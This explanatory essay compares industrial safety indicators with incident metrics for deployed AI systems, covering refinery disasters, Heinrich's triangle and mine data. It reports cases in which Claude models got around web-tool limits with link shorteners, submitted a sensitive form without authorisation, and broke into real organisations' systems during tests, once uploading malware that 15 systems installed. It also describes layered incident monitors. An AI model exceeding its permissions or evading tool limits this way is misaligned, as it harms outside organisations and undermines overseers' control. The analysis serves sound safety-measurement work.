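# Incident metrics for deployed AI systems: lessons from industrial safety indicators

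## What an incident metric is and what it is for

An incident metric is a number that summarises how often, or how badly, a system has caused harm over some period. Factories, refineries and airlines have kept such numbers for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, their regulators and outside researchers now do the same for AI systems, but they agree much less on what to count.

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a loose carpet edge on an office staircase. If a visitor trips on it and breaks a wrist, that is an incident. If someone else trips but grabs the handrail in time, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked (here, the handrail) or through luck. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, in this case the number of times people walk down the stairs. Two falls in a year is a count,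 and dividing the count by the exposure gives a rate, such as two falls in 100,000 descents. Severity is how bad the outcome was, from a bruise to a broken neck. If the firm doubles its staff and leaves the carpet alone, it should expect about four falls a year instead of two, although the stairs are no more dangerous than before.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses these words differently. Its *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004) reserves "accident" for events that injure someone or make them ill, and "incident" for near misses and unsafe conditions. By that usage, the broken wrist is an accident and the grabbed handrail is an incident, so a factory that reports ten incidents may have had no injuries. For AI systems, "incident" usually needs a broader meaning that includes harmful or unauthorised actions by the system, even when nobody can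 identify an injury.

### The recordable injury rate

Much of the industrial argument about metrics concerns one figure, the recordable injury rate. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria*, an employer must record a work injury or illness that leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management*, gives the formula:

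rate = (number of injuries and illnesses × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A firm with 5 recordable injuries in 1,000,000 hours therefore has a rate of 5 × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.0, or one recordable injury a year for every 100 full-time workers. The hours exclude paid holidays and sick leave, because people on leave are not exposed to workplace hazards.

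The Bureau's example is a fictional machinery manufacturer with 200 employees, 7 injuries and 400,000 hours worked, which gives a rate of 3.5. This compares well with the average of 6.5 for firms of its size in the same trade. The company's lead over the median firm, at 4.9, is smaller because a minority of firms with very high rates pull the average up. The rate is also volatile for a company this size, since a single extra injury raises it by half a point.

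The formula also ignores severity. An amputation and a cut that needs stitches each add one to the total. The Bureau partly addresses this with a second rate that counts only the cases in which someone missed work, changed jobs or moved to lighter duties (3 of the 7 in the example, for a rate of 1.5). Neither of the Bureau's rates includes deaths, because its instructions cover only nonfatal cases.

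The rate mostly captures personal safety, the protection of workers from everyday injuries such as falls, trips and cuts. Refineries and chemical plants also have to manage process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery, distinguished the two by how widely harm spreads. A slip or a vehicle accident mostly injures one worker at a time, while a process accident can kill many people at once, including neighbours of the site. Process safety also requires different preventive work, such as inspecting equipment, monitoring corrosion and maintaining alarms, and a plant can neglect all of this for a long time without causing everyday injuries.

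### AI systems in use

Incident metrics for deployed AI concern systems that people already use or encounter, such as chatbots, driverless cars, and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software, websites or other tools. Their incidents vary widely. A chatbot may encourage a user who talks about suicide. Software that takes notes for a doctor may invent a fact. A 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, concerns an Australian patient whose medical record acquired a false claim of drug use. An agent may do something nobody authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-reading tool. Anthropic judged that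 the cases had minimal real-world impact.

The unit of exposure also differs between systems. For driverless cars the natural unit is miles, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes its mileage from California motor vehicle department records. For chatbots it could be users, conversations or messages. For agents the obvious unit is the task, but a task can be a one-minute lookup or many hours of unattended work. Most of these figures are private. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe that for most types of AI harm, outsiders rarely know how many people use a system or how many conversations take place.

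### Where the data come from

The developer sees the most, and it can store and search transcripts, the records of each conversation or agent run. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as layers of automated monitors. Fast classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower and more thorough ones examine whatever the first layer flagged, and periodic reviews of the logs look for failures that both missed.

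A developer can miss incidents even when searching its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was found only when staff were gathering material for an outside investigator. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four happened in tests before release, where the developer had complete records. Once a model runs inside other companies' products, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, no single organisation can see all the signs of harm.

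Complaints fill some of the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Mandatory reports are a newer source. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some developers to notify authorities of certain serious events, which each law defines differently. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires anyone to publish the reports.

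That leaves the public databases, which most outside researchers have to rely on. Two of them matter most, and they work differently.

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database, and its human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) quotes their working definition, which covers alleged harm and "near harm", so driverless Uber cars that ran red lights have their own entry. The database grew from about 750 incidents in 2024 to 1,200 by October 2025, with 5,300 reports attached. Some of that growth comes from adding older incidents. For example, the front page in September 2026 included the arrest of a Kansas police officer that a local television station had covered in October 2022.

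The other is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The monitor is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Among events with an AI theme, a small language model discards those that are plainly irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. Another model writes the summary and compares it with existing entries to catch duplicates. The system gathers articles for four days after an event, and the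 OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Although the number of entries rose nearly tenfold, there were too few individual cases to say much about the change.

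Both databases draw on news reports and share their biases. Mengesha and colleagues note that such collections lean towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or widespread harms. The OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents* that media reports probably cover only a small subset of incidents, yet on the same page it calls the increase exponential. The number of entries may well have grown that fast, but a raw count rises when journalists pay more attention, when more people use AI, or when each use becomes more dangerous, and it is impossible to tell these apart from the count alone.

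### Four uses for a number

People use incident metrics mainly to look for trends in one system, compare systems or companies, decide whether to hold back or withdraw a release, and account to outsiders such as regulators, customers and the public. A metric that works well for one of these purposes can be useless or misleading for another.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. Their estimates were about 2.4 million bad responses in 4 million conversations for 2024, and about 4 million in 12 million for 2025. The share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third, while the total rose by about 1.6 million. A developer who wants to know whether its safety work is having an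 effect should look at the share, but a health ministry should look at the total, and would have reason to feel misled if the developer gave it only the share.

These estimates are rough because they apply figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot as well. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty, they gave only 59% weight to their own reading, that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and 32% to "unclassifiable".

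A metric must meet stricter requirements if it is used to compare companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. That is good evidence of a trend, but percentage reductions cannot be used to rank companies unless their starting rates are also known. A company that cuts bad responses by 80%, from 10% to 2%, still has a higher rate than one that cuts them by 65%, from 2% to 0.7%.

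The choice of unit can mislead just as much. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, quotes two figures from the same OpenAI analysis, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. (Both figures describe the users' state rather than ChatGPT's behaviour, so they measure risk among users rather than incidents.) If one company published the first figure and a rival published the second, the rival's users would seem seven times less troubled even if the two groups were the same. Neither percentage is much use to the public, either. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people a week.

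Decisions to stop are different because they often depend on a handful of cases. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test transcripts on July 23, 2026, and halted all such tests the same day, after finding some in which Claude might have reached the real internet. It eventually confirmed four incidents involving seven test runs. Seven runs among the 481 million transcripts in the wider search is a rate of about one in 69 million. This reassuringly low rate is close to meaningless, because most of those transcripts came from work in which Claude had no opportunity to attack a real company. In one of the seven runs, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic was right to act before it had a rate. The number of incidents would be a poor guide to the trend, though. It rose from three to four because staff searched more records,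 and the fourth incident was older than the other three.

Injury rates are a fair way to compare how well two refineries protect their workers from falls and cuts, but a bad basis for deciding whether either refinery is safe to run. The BP panel found that the company had made this mistake by reading better injury figures as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The panel also warned that time without a major accident does not show that a plant is safe. AI developers could easily repeat the error because they have a great many mild incidents to count and very few grave ones. They can choose what to count, what to divide it by, and how much extra weight to give graver incidents. The question is which of those counts, rates and weights would warn of the worst outcomes as well as describe the common ones.

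## Disasters at sites with good injury records

The Longford gas plant in Australia, BP's refinery at Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig all had good injury figures shortly before they exploded. Each also showed signs of danger, but most of these concerned equipment and procedures that had not yet hurt anyone, so they could not have shown up in an injury rate.

### Longford, 1998

Esso's natural gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, used a flow of warm oil in part of its process. On September 25, 1998, the pumps that moved the oil stopped. A heat exchanger that normally ran hot cooled to far below freezing, and its steel turned brittle. When operators restarted the warm oil, the sudden heat cracked the exchanger open, and the escaping gas caught fire. Two workers died, eight were injured, and much of Victoria had no gas for more than two weeks. A Royal Commission concluded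 that the operators had not known how dangerous the cold metal was. Esso had also planned a hazard study for that part of the plant but never carried it out.

Many companies at the time judged safety by the lost-time injury rate, which counts only injuries bad enough to keep someone off work. Longford's rate was "impeccable", according to Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who wrote a book about the disaster. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) describes an unusual cold-temperature incident at the plant before the explosion that Esso should have treated as a warning but did not. Such an incident raises the lost-time injury rate only if someone is hurt badly enough to miss work. Hopkins compares the plant with an airline, where nobody would use the staff's injury rate to judge whether the aircraft are safe to fly.

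### Texas City, 2005

BP acquired the Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its final report on the explosion there in March 2007.

On March 23, 2005, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into the unit's 52-metre distillation tower for more than three hours while the outlet valve was closed. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 48 metres high, but the control room display showed 2.4 metres. The gauge behind that display indicated that the level was dropping, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off.

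Liquid then spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower. The pressure at the bottom of that pipe roughly tripled, and three relief valves opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum with a 34-metre stack that vented into the open air. The drum was a 1950s design with no flare to burn off what came out. Liquid shot from the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum.

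BP's Texas City refinery had a very low recordable injury rate. In July 2004 its managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing division that it was the "best ever". Earlier that year a ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire, and a contractor had died in a fall inside a tower. In September, hot water and steam burned two more workers to death.

A site can have three deaths in a year and still have an excellent injury rate because BP counted each death the same as any other recordable injury. The official US rate excludes deaths altogether. The refinery had about 4,550 employees and contractors in 2006, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel). If each of them works 2,000 hours a year, one death raises the rate by about 0.02 and three raise it by less than 0.07.

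The injury rate also left out earlier events involving the equipment that later exploded. The CSB counted eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. Three did not appear in any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Before the final start-up, managers knew that the gauge, the sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure valve were faulty but went ahead without repairing them.

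There was similar evidence for the whole refinery. A study that BP commissioned in 2002 counted more than 80 releases of oil and gas products in 2000 and 2001, and warned of a possible major accident. The Baker panel later obtained BP's own counts of overdue inspections and of losses of containment, meaning escapes of material from pipes and vessels.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
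| Losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections, all types | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Overdue inspections, pressure vessels | not available | 548 | 696 |
| Overdue inspections, storage tanks | 58 | 9 | 342 |
| Overdue inspections, relief valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |

Losses of containment at the Texas City refinery rose by 52% in two years. Better reporting could explain some of a rise like that, although staff there were, if anything, afraid to report. The total number of overdue inspections was far below its 2000 level of 8,050 and rose by only 9% between 2003 and 2004. But overdue tank inspections rose from 9 to 342 in that last year, and the total rose so little because the refinery was catching up on its relief valves. A total can therefore obscure a large increase in one component, even when every component concerns process safety.

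Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery in late 2004 reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and found that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". A safety plan dated March 15, 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery sent supervisors a summary saying that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

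According to the CSB report, BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is the most important detail in the report because, without it, one could argue that BP would have neglected the refinery whatever the injury rates were. The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates. It concentrated on inspecting sites where they were high, and the CSB concluded that this drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents.

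### What the Baker panel found

The Baker panel looked at all five of BP's US refineries, but its brief excluded the causes of the explosion. Its central finding was that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. Executives knew that their injury rates were better than the industry average and improving, but they understood process safety poorly, and the combination gave them false confidence. They realised only after the explosion that injury rates and process safety were not correlated.

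The panel did not blame BP for working on everyday safety. In 2003, driving caused 70% of deaths among BP's employees and contractors, so a campaign for safer driving was a sensible way to save lives. The problem was that executives received little information about anything else. The refining business's annual safety report for 2005 tracked eight measures, four on injuries and driving and four on the environment. In 2003 BP's central safety staff told a board committee that they would start monitoring losses of containment and overdue inspections, but their report the following year gave no figures for either.

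After three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP had already acknowledged to the British regulator that figures for days away from work could "provide a false sense of security". Three BP process safety engineers made much the same point in a 2004 article. One of them, according to the CSB, was the process safety manager at Texas City.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig owned by Transocean, to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, the crew was preparing to seal the well and leave it. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out, and the crew tested it by lowering the pressure in the well and watching for signs of flow. The pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. The crew attributed the reading to a harmless cause and treated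 the test as a success.

The crew then began pumping in seawater to replace the heavy drilling mud, whose weight had held down the oil and gas in the well. Removing the mud allowed oil and gas to flow past the failed cement, unnoticed for almost an hour (CSB, 2016). The next safeguard was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can shut off a well, but it depended mainly on people noticing the flow and closing the valves in time. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

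Executives from BP and Transocean were on board the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The presidential commission that investigated the spill described a close call that this record left out. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had also passed a pressure test, started replacing mud with seawater and missed the signs that the well was flowing, but they shut it in. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The Deepwater Horizon's chief electronics technician also testified that the rig's general alarm would not sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night.

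This case shows that a rig can have an excellent lost-time injury record while several of its defences against a blowout are in poor condition. It is weaker evidence than Texas City of how an injury record affects management. Celebrating seven good years does not prove that anyone skipped a check because of them, and there is no equivalent of the BP executives who held off from intervening.

When the CSB presented its preliminary findings on the rig in July 2012, its chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, said that several past investigations had also found companies watching injury rates while "virtually overlooking" process safety (Insurance Journal, 2012). His examples of what they overlooked included leaks, failed automatic shut-offs and relief valves that had opened. Seven years after Texas City, another board member, Mark Griffon, told the CSB (2012) hearing that companies were still linking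 bonuses to injury rates.

### Why a total of all injuries misses explosions

One premise of the argument against using injury totals to judge the risk of a disaster is that everyday injuries and explosions have different causes. People fall because a floor is wet, a rail is missing or they are rushing to finish. The tower at Texas City overflowed because a gauge was faulty, an alarm failed to sound and a valve was closed. Better handrails would have prevented some of the falls but would not have stopped the tower from overflowing.

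The other premise is that everyday accidents cause many more injuries than disasters do. Hopkins points out that the same is true of deaths. If both premises are true, a count of all injuries mostly measures everyday safety and barely reflects the risk of an explosion.

A hypothetical example shows how little the injury rate responds to the risk of an explosion. A refinery with 4,500 workers has 45 everyday injuries a year, a recordable injury rate of 1.0, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would injure 200 people. Explosions add an average of 0.2 injuries a year (200 ÷ 1,000), for an expected total of 45.2. The managers then cut everyday injuries by a fifth, to 36, but let the equipment decay until the annual chance of an explosion is 1 in 100. Explosions now add an average of 2 injuries a year, so the expected total falls to 38 even though an explosion is ten times as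 likely.

In practice the signal is even weaker, because the injuries from explosions average two a year but are concentrated in about one year in 100. In the other 99, the refinery reports about 36 injuries and a rate of 0.8. Its managers would see a 20% improvement and could not tell from the rate that the site had become ten times more likely to blow up.

The argument depends on both premises, and either may be false at some sites. In a plant where small leaks often burned people, the injury rate would contain some information about leaks. At a site with very few everyday injuries, process accidents could make up a larger share of the total, but they would probably still be too rare to give a usable rate. Hopkins argues that a rate is meaningful only if the events behind it happen often enough, so a single site should count something more frequent than catastrophes, such as losses of containment.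 Texas City had hundreds of those a year.

Hopkins also disagrees with the Baker panel's criticism of BP for relying on lagging indicators, which measure harm or failure that has already happened. He replies that losses of containment are also failures that have already happened, yet the panel wanted BP to count them. On this view, which seems right, the injury rate misled BP because it measured the wrong hazard, and a more up-to-date injury rate would have been just as misleading.

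### Whether bad management causes both

One objection is that the same people run the site, whether the risk is an injury or an explosion. A company that skimps on training and lets people ignore the rules should have more of both. A low injury rate would then be at least some evidence that explosions are less likely, even though falls and explosions have different immediate causes.

Evidence from Texas City gives some support to the idea that everyday injuries and major accidents share causes. BP had cut the refinery's central training staff from 28 to 8, and better training might have prevented falls as well as overfilled towers. The consultants who surveyed the refinery thought that working around dangerous equipment contributed to the personal risks people took. One of the three deaths there in 2004 was from a fall, so everyday safety was probably worse than the injury rate suggested.

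Overall, though, the evidence from the refinery goes against the objection. The 2002 study found excellent personal safety but deficiencies in process safety at the same site under the same management. Over the next two years, the injury rate fell to its lowest level ever while losses of containment rose by half. If bad management had been pushing both in the same direction, the injury rate should have risen too.

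The likely explanation is that managers worked on what they measured. In 2001 they had attributed 90% of injuries to unsafe acts by workers, and they built their safety programme around that idea. The programme produced 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004, but according to the CSB it did not typically examine process safety or management decisions. After the two deaths from burns in September 2004, the head of the refinery acknowledged that nobody had broken the work rules, but the presentation to senior executives the next month still described the site's safety problems mainly as casual compliance and personal risk-taking.

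So management quality may well affect both kinds of accident, but the injury rate can still be a poor guide to that quality. Once managers target the injury rate directly, it mostly reflects how much effort they put into lowering it. The refinery's reported rate may also have been too low. BP's investigators found no direct evidence of deliberate under-reporting, but they thought the refinery's reward system could encourage it. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed incidents that staff had not reported "in fear of consequences" as a key risk.

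These three cases show that a low injury rate does not prove a plant is safe, though a high rate may still be a bad sign. They cannot show how strongly injuries and explosions are related across an industry. They are famous partly because the disasters followed such good figures, and a fair test would also have to include plants with poor figures and plants that never exploded.

### The same problem in AI figures

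The closest AI equivalent of the injury rate is the share of a model's answers that break the developer's rules. Most violations are mild, such as a rude reply or medical advice without the required warning. The equivalent of an explosion is a rare, consequential action by an agent, such as deleting a company's records or breaking into someone else's computers.

Both premises carry over reasonably well to AI systems. Whether a chatbot gives a bad answer depends mainly on its training and output filters. Whether an agent does serious damage also depends on which passwords it holds, which systems it can change, whether a person must approve its actions and whether anyone is watching. A developer can improve the filters without changing the agent's permissions. Bad answers are also far more common than destructive actions, if only because people ask so many questions.

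Suppose that a model handles 100 million conversations a month and that 0.1% of them, or 100,000, contain a violation. The model also carries out 1 million agent tasks a month and does something destructive in 1 of every 100,000, or 10 in total. The developer then releases a version that halves the violation rate. Customers like it, give it wider permissions and assign it 10 million agent tasks a month, and the rate of destructive actions doubles to 2 in 100,000.

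| Per month | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a violation | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Destructive agent actions | 10 | 200 |
| Headline rate (both, divided by all conversations and tasks) | 0.099% | 0.046% |

The headline rate has fallen by more than half, but there are 20 times as many destructive actions. If the developer leaves agent tasks out of the headline rate, it improves by about as much, and the destructive actions are not counted anywhere. In that respect, an AI developer could be worse informed than BP, whose injury figures would at least have included the victims of an explosion after it happened.

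A real developer's figures need not move like this, and the refinery cases don't show that they will. But common events do outweigh rare ones in an overall rate. For example, the seven test runs in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems would not have visibly changed any overall violation rate. Likewise, the improvement OpenAI reported in ChatGPT's responses to people in distress has no bearing on what an agent might do with a customer's passwords.

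The parallel is weaker in other respects. The faulty gauge at Texas City was on one tower, and BP's other refineries had their own equipment and practices. One AI model serves every user, so any flaw in it is present everywhere at once. This helps with measurement, because a failure that happens once in a million tasks will occur about 100 times a day if the model does 100 million tasks a day. A developer can therefore count some events that might not occur at a single refinery in decades, provided it can recognise them in its records.

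Failures of AI agents may not be spread evenly over time. If someone discovers and publishes an instruction that makes an agent hand over passwords, thousands of agents could fail on the same afternoon after months in which none did. A failure rate based on those months is calculated as if each task's outcome were independent of the others. It could be accurate for ordinary use and still badly underestimate the chance of many failures at once.

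AI systems can also change faster than refineries. Texas City deteriorated over more than a decade (total maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999), and replacing a stack there required expensive engineering work. A developer can sometimes correct a model for all its users overnight, but can also introduce a new flaw just as quickly, and the good figures from previous months then apply to a version that nobody uses any more. Refineries change too, but a year of injury data usually covers much the same plant throughout.

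The objection about bad management may also be stronger for AI. A twisted ankle and a corroded pipe have little in common except the employer, but the same model produces both the mildly bad answers and the destructive actions. If training has given it a tendency to cut corners or hide its mistakes, that tendency could show up in both. Mild failures of that sort would then help predict grave ones, though rude replies probably would not. Developers could test whether the models that cut corners most often in small tasks also do the most damage when they have enough access to cause it.

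## Whether minor incidents predict major ones

Many safety programmes assume that a workplace with fewer small accidents will also have fewer disasters, though Texas City did not fit this pattern. The assumption goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published the textbook *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931.

### Heinrich's and Bird's ratios

Heinrich estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. The word "major" is misleading because, as the safety consultant Fred Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich*, Heinrich applied it to any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation office. Only first-aid cases, such as scratches and bruises, counted as minor. By that definition, nearly every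 injury in today's recordable rate is major. Manuele describes a safety director who thought the triangle was confirmed because the company had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work, but all 31 cases were major by Heinrich's definition.

In 1969 Frank Bird, who like Heinrich worked for an insurer, produced a second version of Heinrich's ratio from about 1.75 million accident reports by 297 companies. For each serious injury he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 that caused neither injury nor damage. The 600 came from interviews with workers, since companies rarely recorded such events. Bird had far more data than Heinrich, but his ratio is an average over many industries, and an individual company's ratio could be very different.

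People use the triangle to support three different claims:

- The ratio of minor to major accidents is fixed.
- Minor and major accidents have the same causes.
- Cutting minor accidents by some percentage cuts major ones by the same percentage.

Heinrich wrote that, in average cases, the main causes of no-injury accidents are "identical" to those of major injuries. But even a ratio of minor to major accidents that held across many companies would not show what happens to major accidents when one company reduces its minor ones.

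### Manuele's critique

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because nobody has his files. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of the textbook, said that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. Those editions define the ratio differently. The first states that all 330 accidents have the same cause. The second instead describes similar accidents "of the same kind", and the third adds that they involve the same person. Heinrich made these changes without altering the numbers 300, 29 and 1 or citing new data.

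Heinrich did not say how many cases he had studied until the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, when he gave the number as "over 5,000". If the ratio held in that sample, more than 4,500 of the cases were accidents without an injury. Employers rarely kept files on those, and Heinrich complained that there was little data even on minor injuries. Manuele doubts that the database ever existed. He also notes that the ratio cannot apply to every kind of accident. If it did, a builder who fell ten storeys through an unguarded hole would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

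Manuele's insurance data matter more than the missing records, because a ratio can be correct even when its records are missing. The frequency of American workers' compensation claims fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008, but small claims fell the most. Between 1999 and 2003, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. Cost is an imperfect measure of severity, but this is good evidence that serious injuries do not fall in proportion to minor ones. The two may still be related, because the expensive claims also fell.

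Manuele's argument that serious injuries have their own causes is weaker. It rests mostly on his experience as a consultant, and he thought that about 80% of the about 1,700 investigation reports he had read dealt inadequately with causes. He also cites a study of 91,773 injuries in Pennsylvania in 1953 to show that most accidents have several causes. Hazardous conditions played a part in 92% of the nonfatal injuries and 94% of the deaths, and unsafe acts in 93% and 97%. In these broad categories, fatal and nonfatal accidents have the same causes. But "unsafe act" covers both running on a wet floor and walking under a suspended load, so the similarity doesn't help identify which accidents could kill someone.

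### Tests on construction, airlines and mines

Two well-known studies found the opposite of what the triangle predicts. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more frequent when reported nonfatal accidents were less frequent. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more nonfatal incidents tended, if anything, to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. These results don't show that incidents protect people, because careful organisations may report more of them, and fatal airline crashes are so rare that one or two can completely change an airline's ranking. But both results count against using minor incidents to rank companies by their risk of a disaster.

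The best evidence for the triangle comes from American mines, which must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and explosions, even if nobody is hurt. Yorio and Moore used these reports to follow 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018). They counted each mine's incidents in one year and checked whether anyone died there the next year. The rates below are per 200,000 hours worked. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event was associated with 10% higher odds of a death the following year.

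| Type of event | Total | Rate, no death next year | Rate, death next year | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.70 | 3.62 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 0.87 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event, no injury | 22,140 | 0.18 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

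Taken alone, every type of event predicted deaths. Much of this was due to size, because bigger mines have more events of every type and more deaths. After adjustment for hours worked and the other types of event (last column), the two categories that make up most of the total no longer predicted deaths, but disabling injuries and events in which nobody was hurt still did.

The totals don't form a triangle. For every disabling injury there were about 62 injuries with lost or restricted days, 30 lesser injuries and 14 events without an injury. The last number is so low because mines have to report only some kinds of injury-free event, so different reporting rules would have produced a different shape from the same accidents.

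Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 no-injury events add as much risk as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the unadjusted figures give about 25 events (1.08 to the 25th power is slightly more than 6.63), and the adjusted figures give about 16. The ratio varies too much with the choice of model to be a constant, and Yorio and Moore also conclude that there is no fixed ratio.

In the table, mines where someone died the next year had reported no-injury events at nearly seven times the rate of other mines, but injuries with lost or restricted days at only about twice the rate. About 75% of the no-injury events were unplanned falls of rock from a roof or a working face, and many of these could easily have killed someone. Many of the injuries probably did not involve such a deadly hazard.

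However, roof falls may have predicted deaths partly because they showed which mines were underground. Nearly half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, which generally have no roof to fall in, and the model did not adjust for the type of mine. The study also did not test what happens when a mine reduces its minor incidents. Yorio and Moore nevertheless write that a decline in severe events "of an unknown proportion should be expected". That is plausible for preventing roof falls, but the study gives little reason to expect it from preventing cut fingers. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also finds that lower-severity incidents can predict deaths in mines, but it uses the same federal databases, so it is not independent confirmation.

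Yorio and Moore found a pattern closer to the safety triangle when they grouped mines by the average number of lost or restricted days per incident. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that averaged one to three days had no higher odds of a death than mines that averaged none, while mines that averaged more than ten had 64% higher odds. They tried a variety of groupings before choosing these, which makes a clear pattern easier to find. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence, in which very mild injuries predict deaths poorly or not at all.

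Findings like these have led some safety professionals to treat serious injuries and fatalities as a separate class. They sort incidents mainly by how bad each could easily have been, rather than by how bad it was. When the consultancy BST applied this approach to seven large companies around 2010, it judged that only about a fifth of recordable injuries had the potential to be serious or fatal. Manuele has also called for major changes in risk management aimed specifically at these injuries. The sorting depends on judgement, and two investigators may disagree about what could easily have happened, but a rough judgement of potential is probably more useful than an exact count of injuries that are mostly sprains.

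### When small events are informative

A simple formula explains why the evidence is so mixed. Suppose that a site has several kinds of minor event. The number of events of each kind is n, and the chance that an event of that kind turns into a major one is p. Then:

expected major events = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

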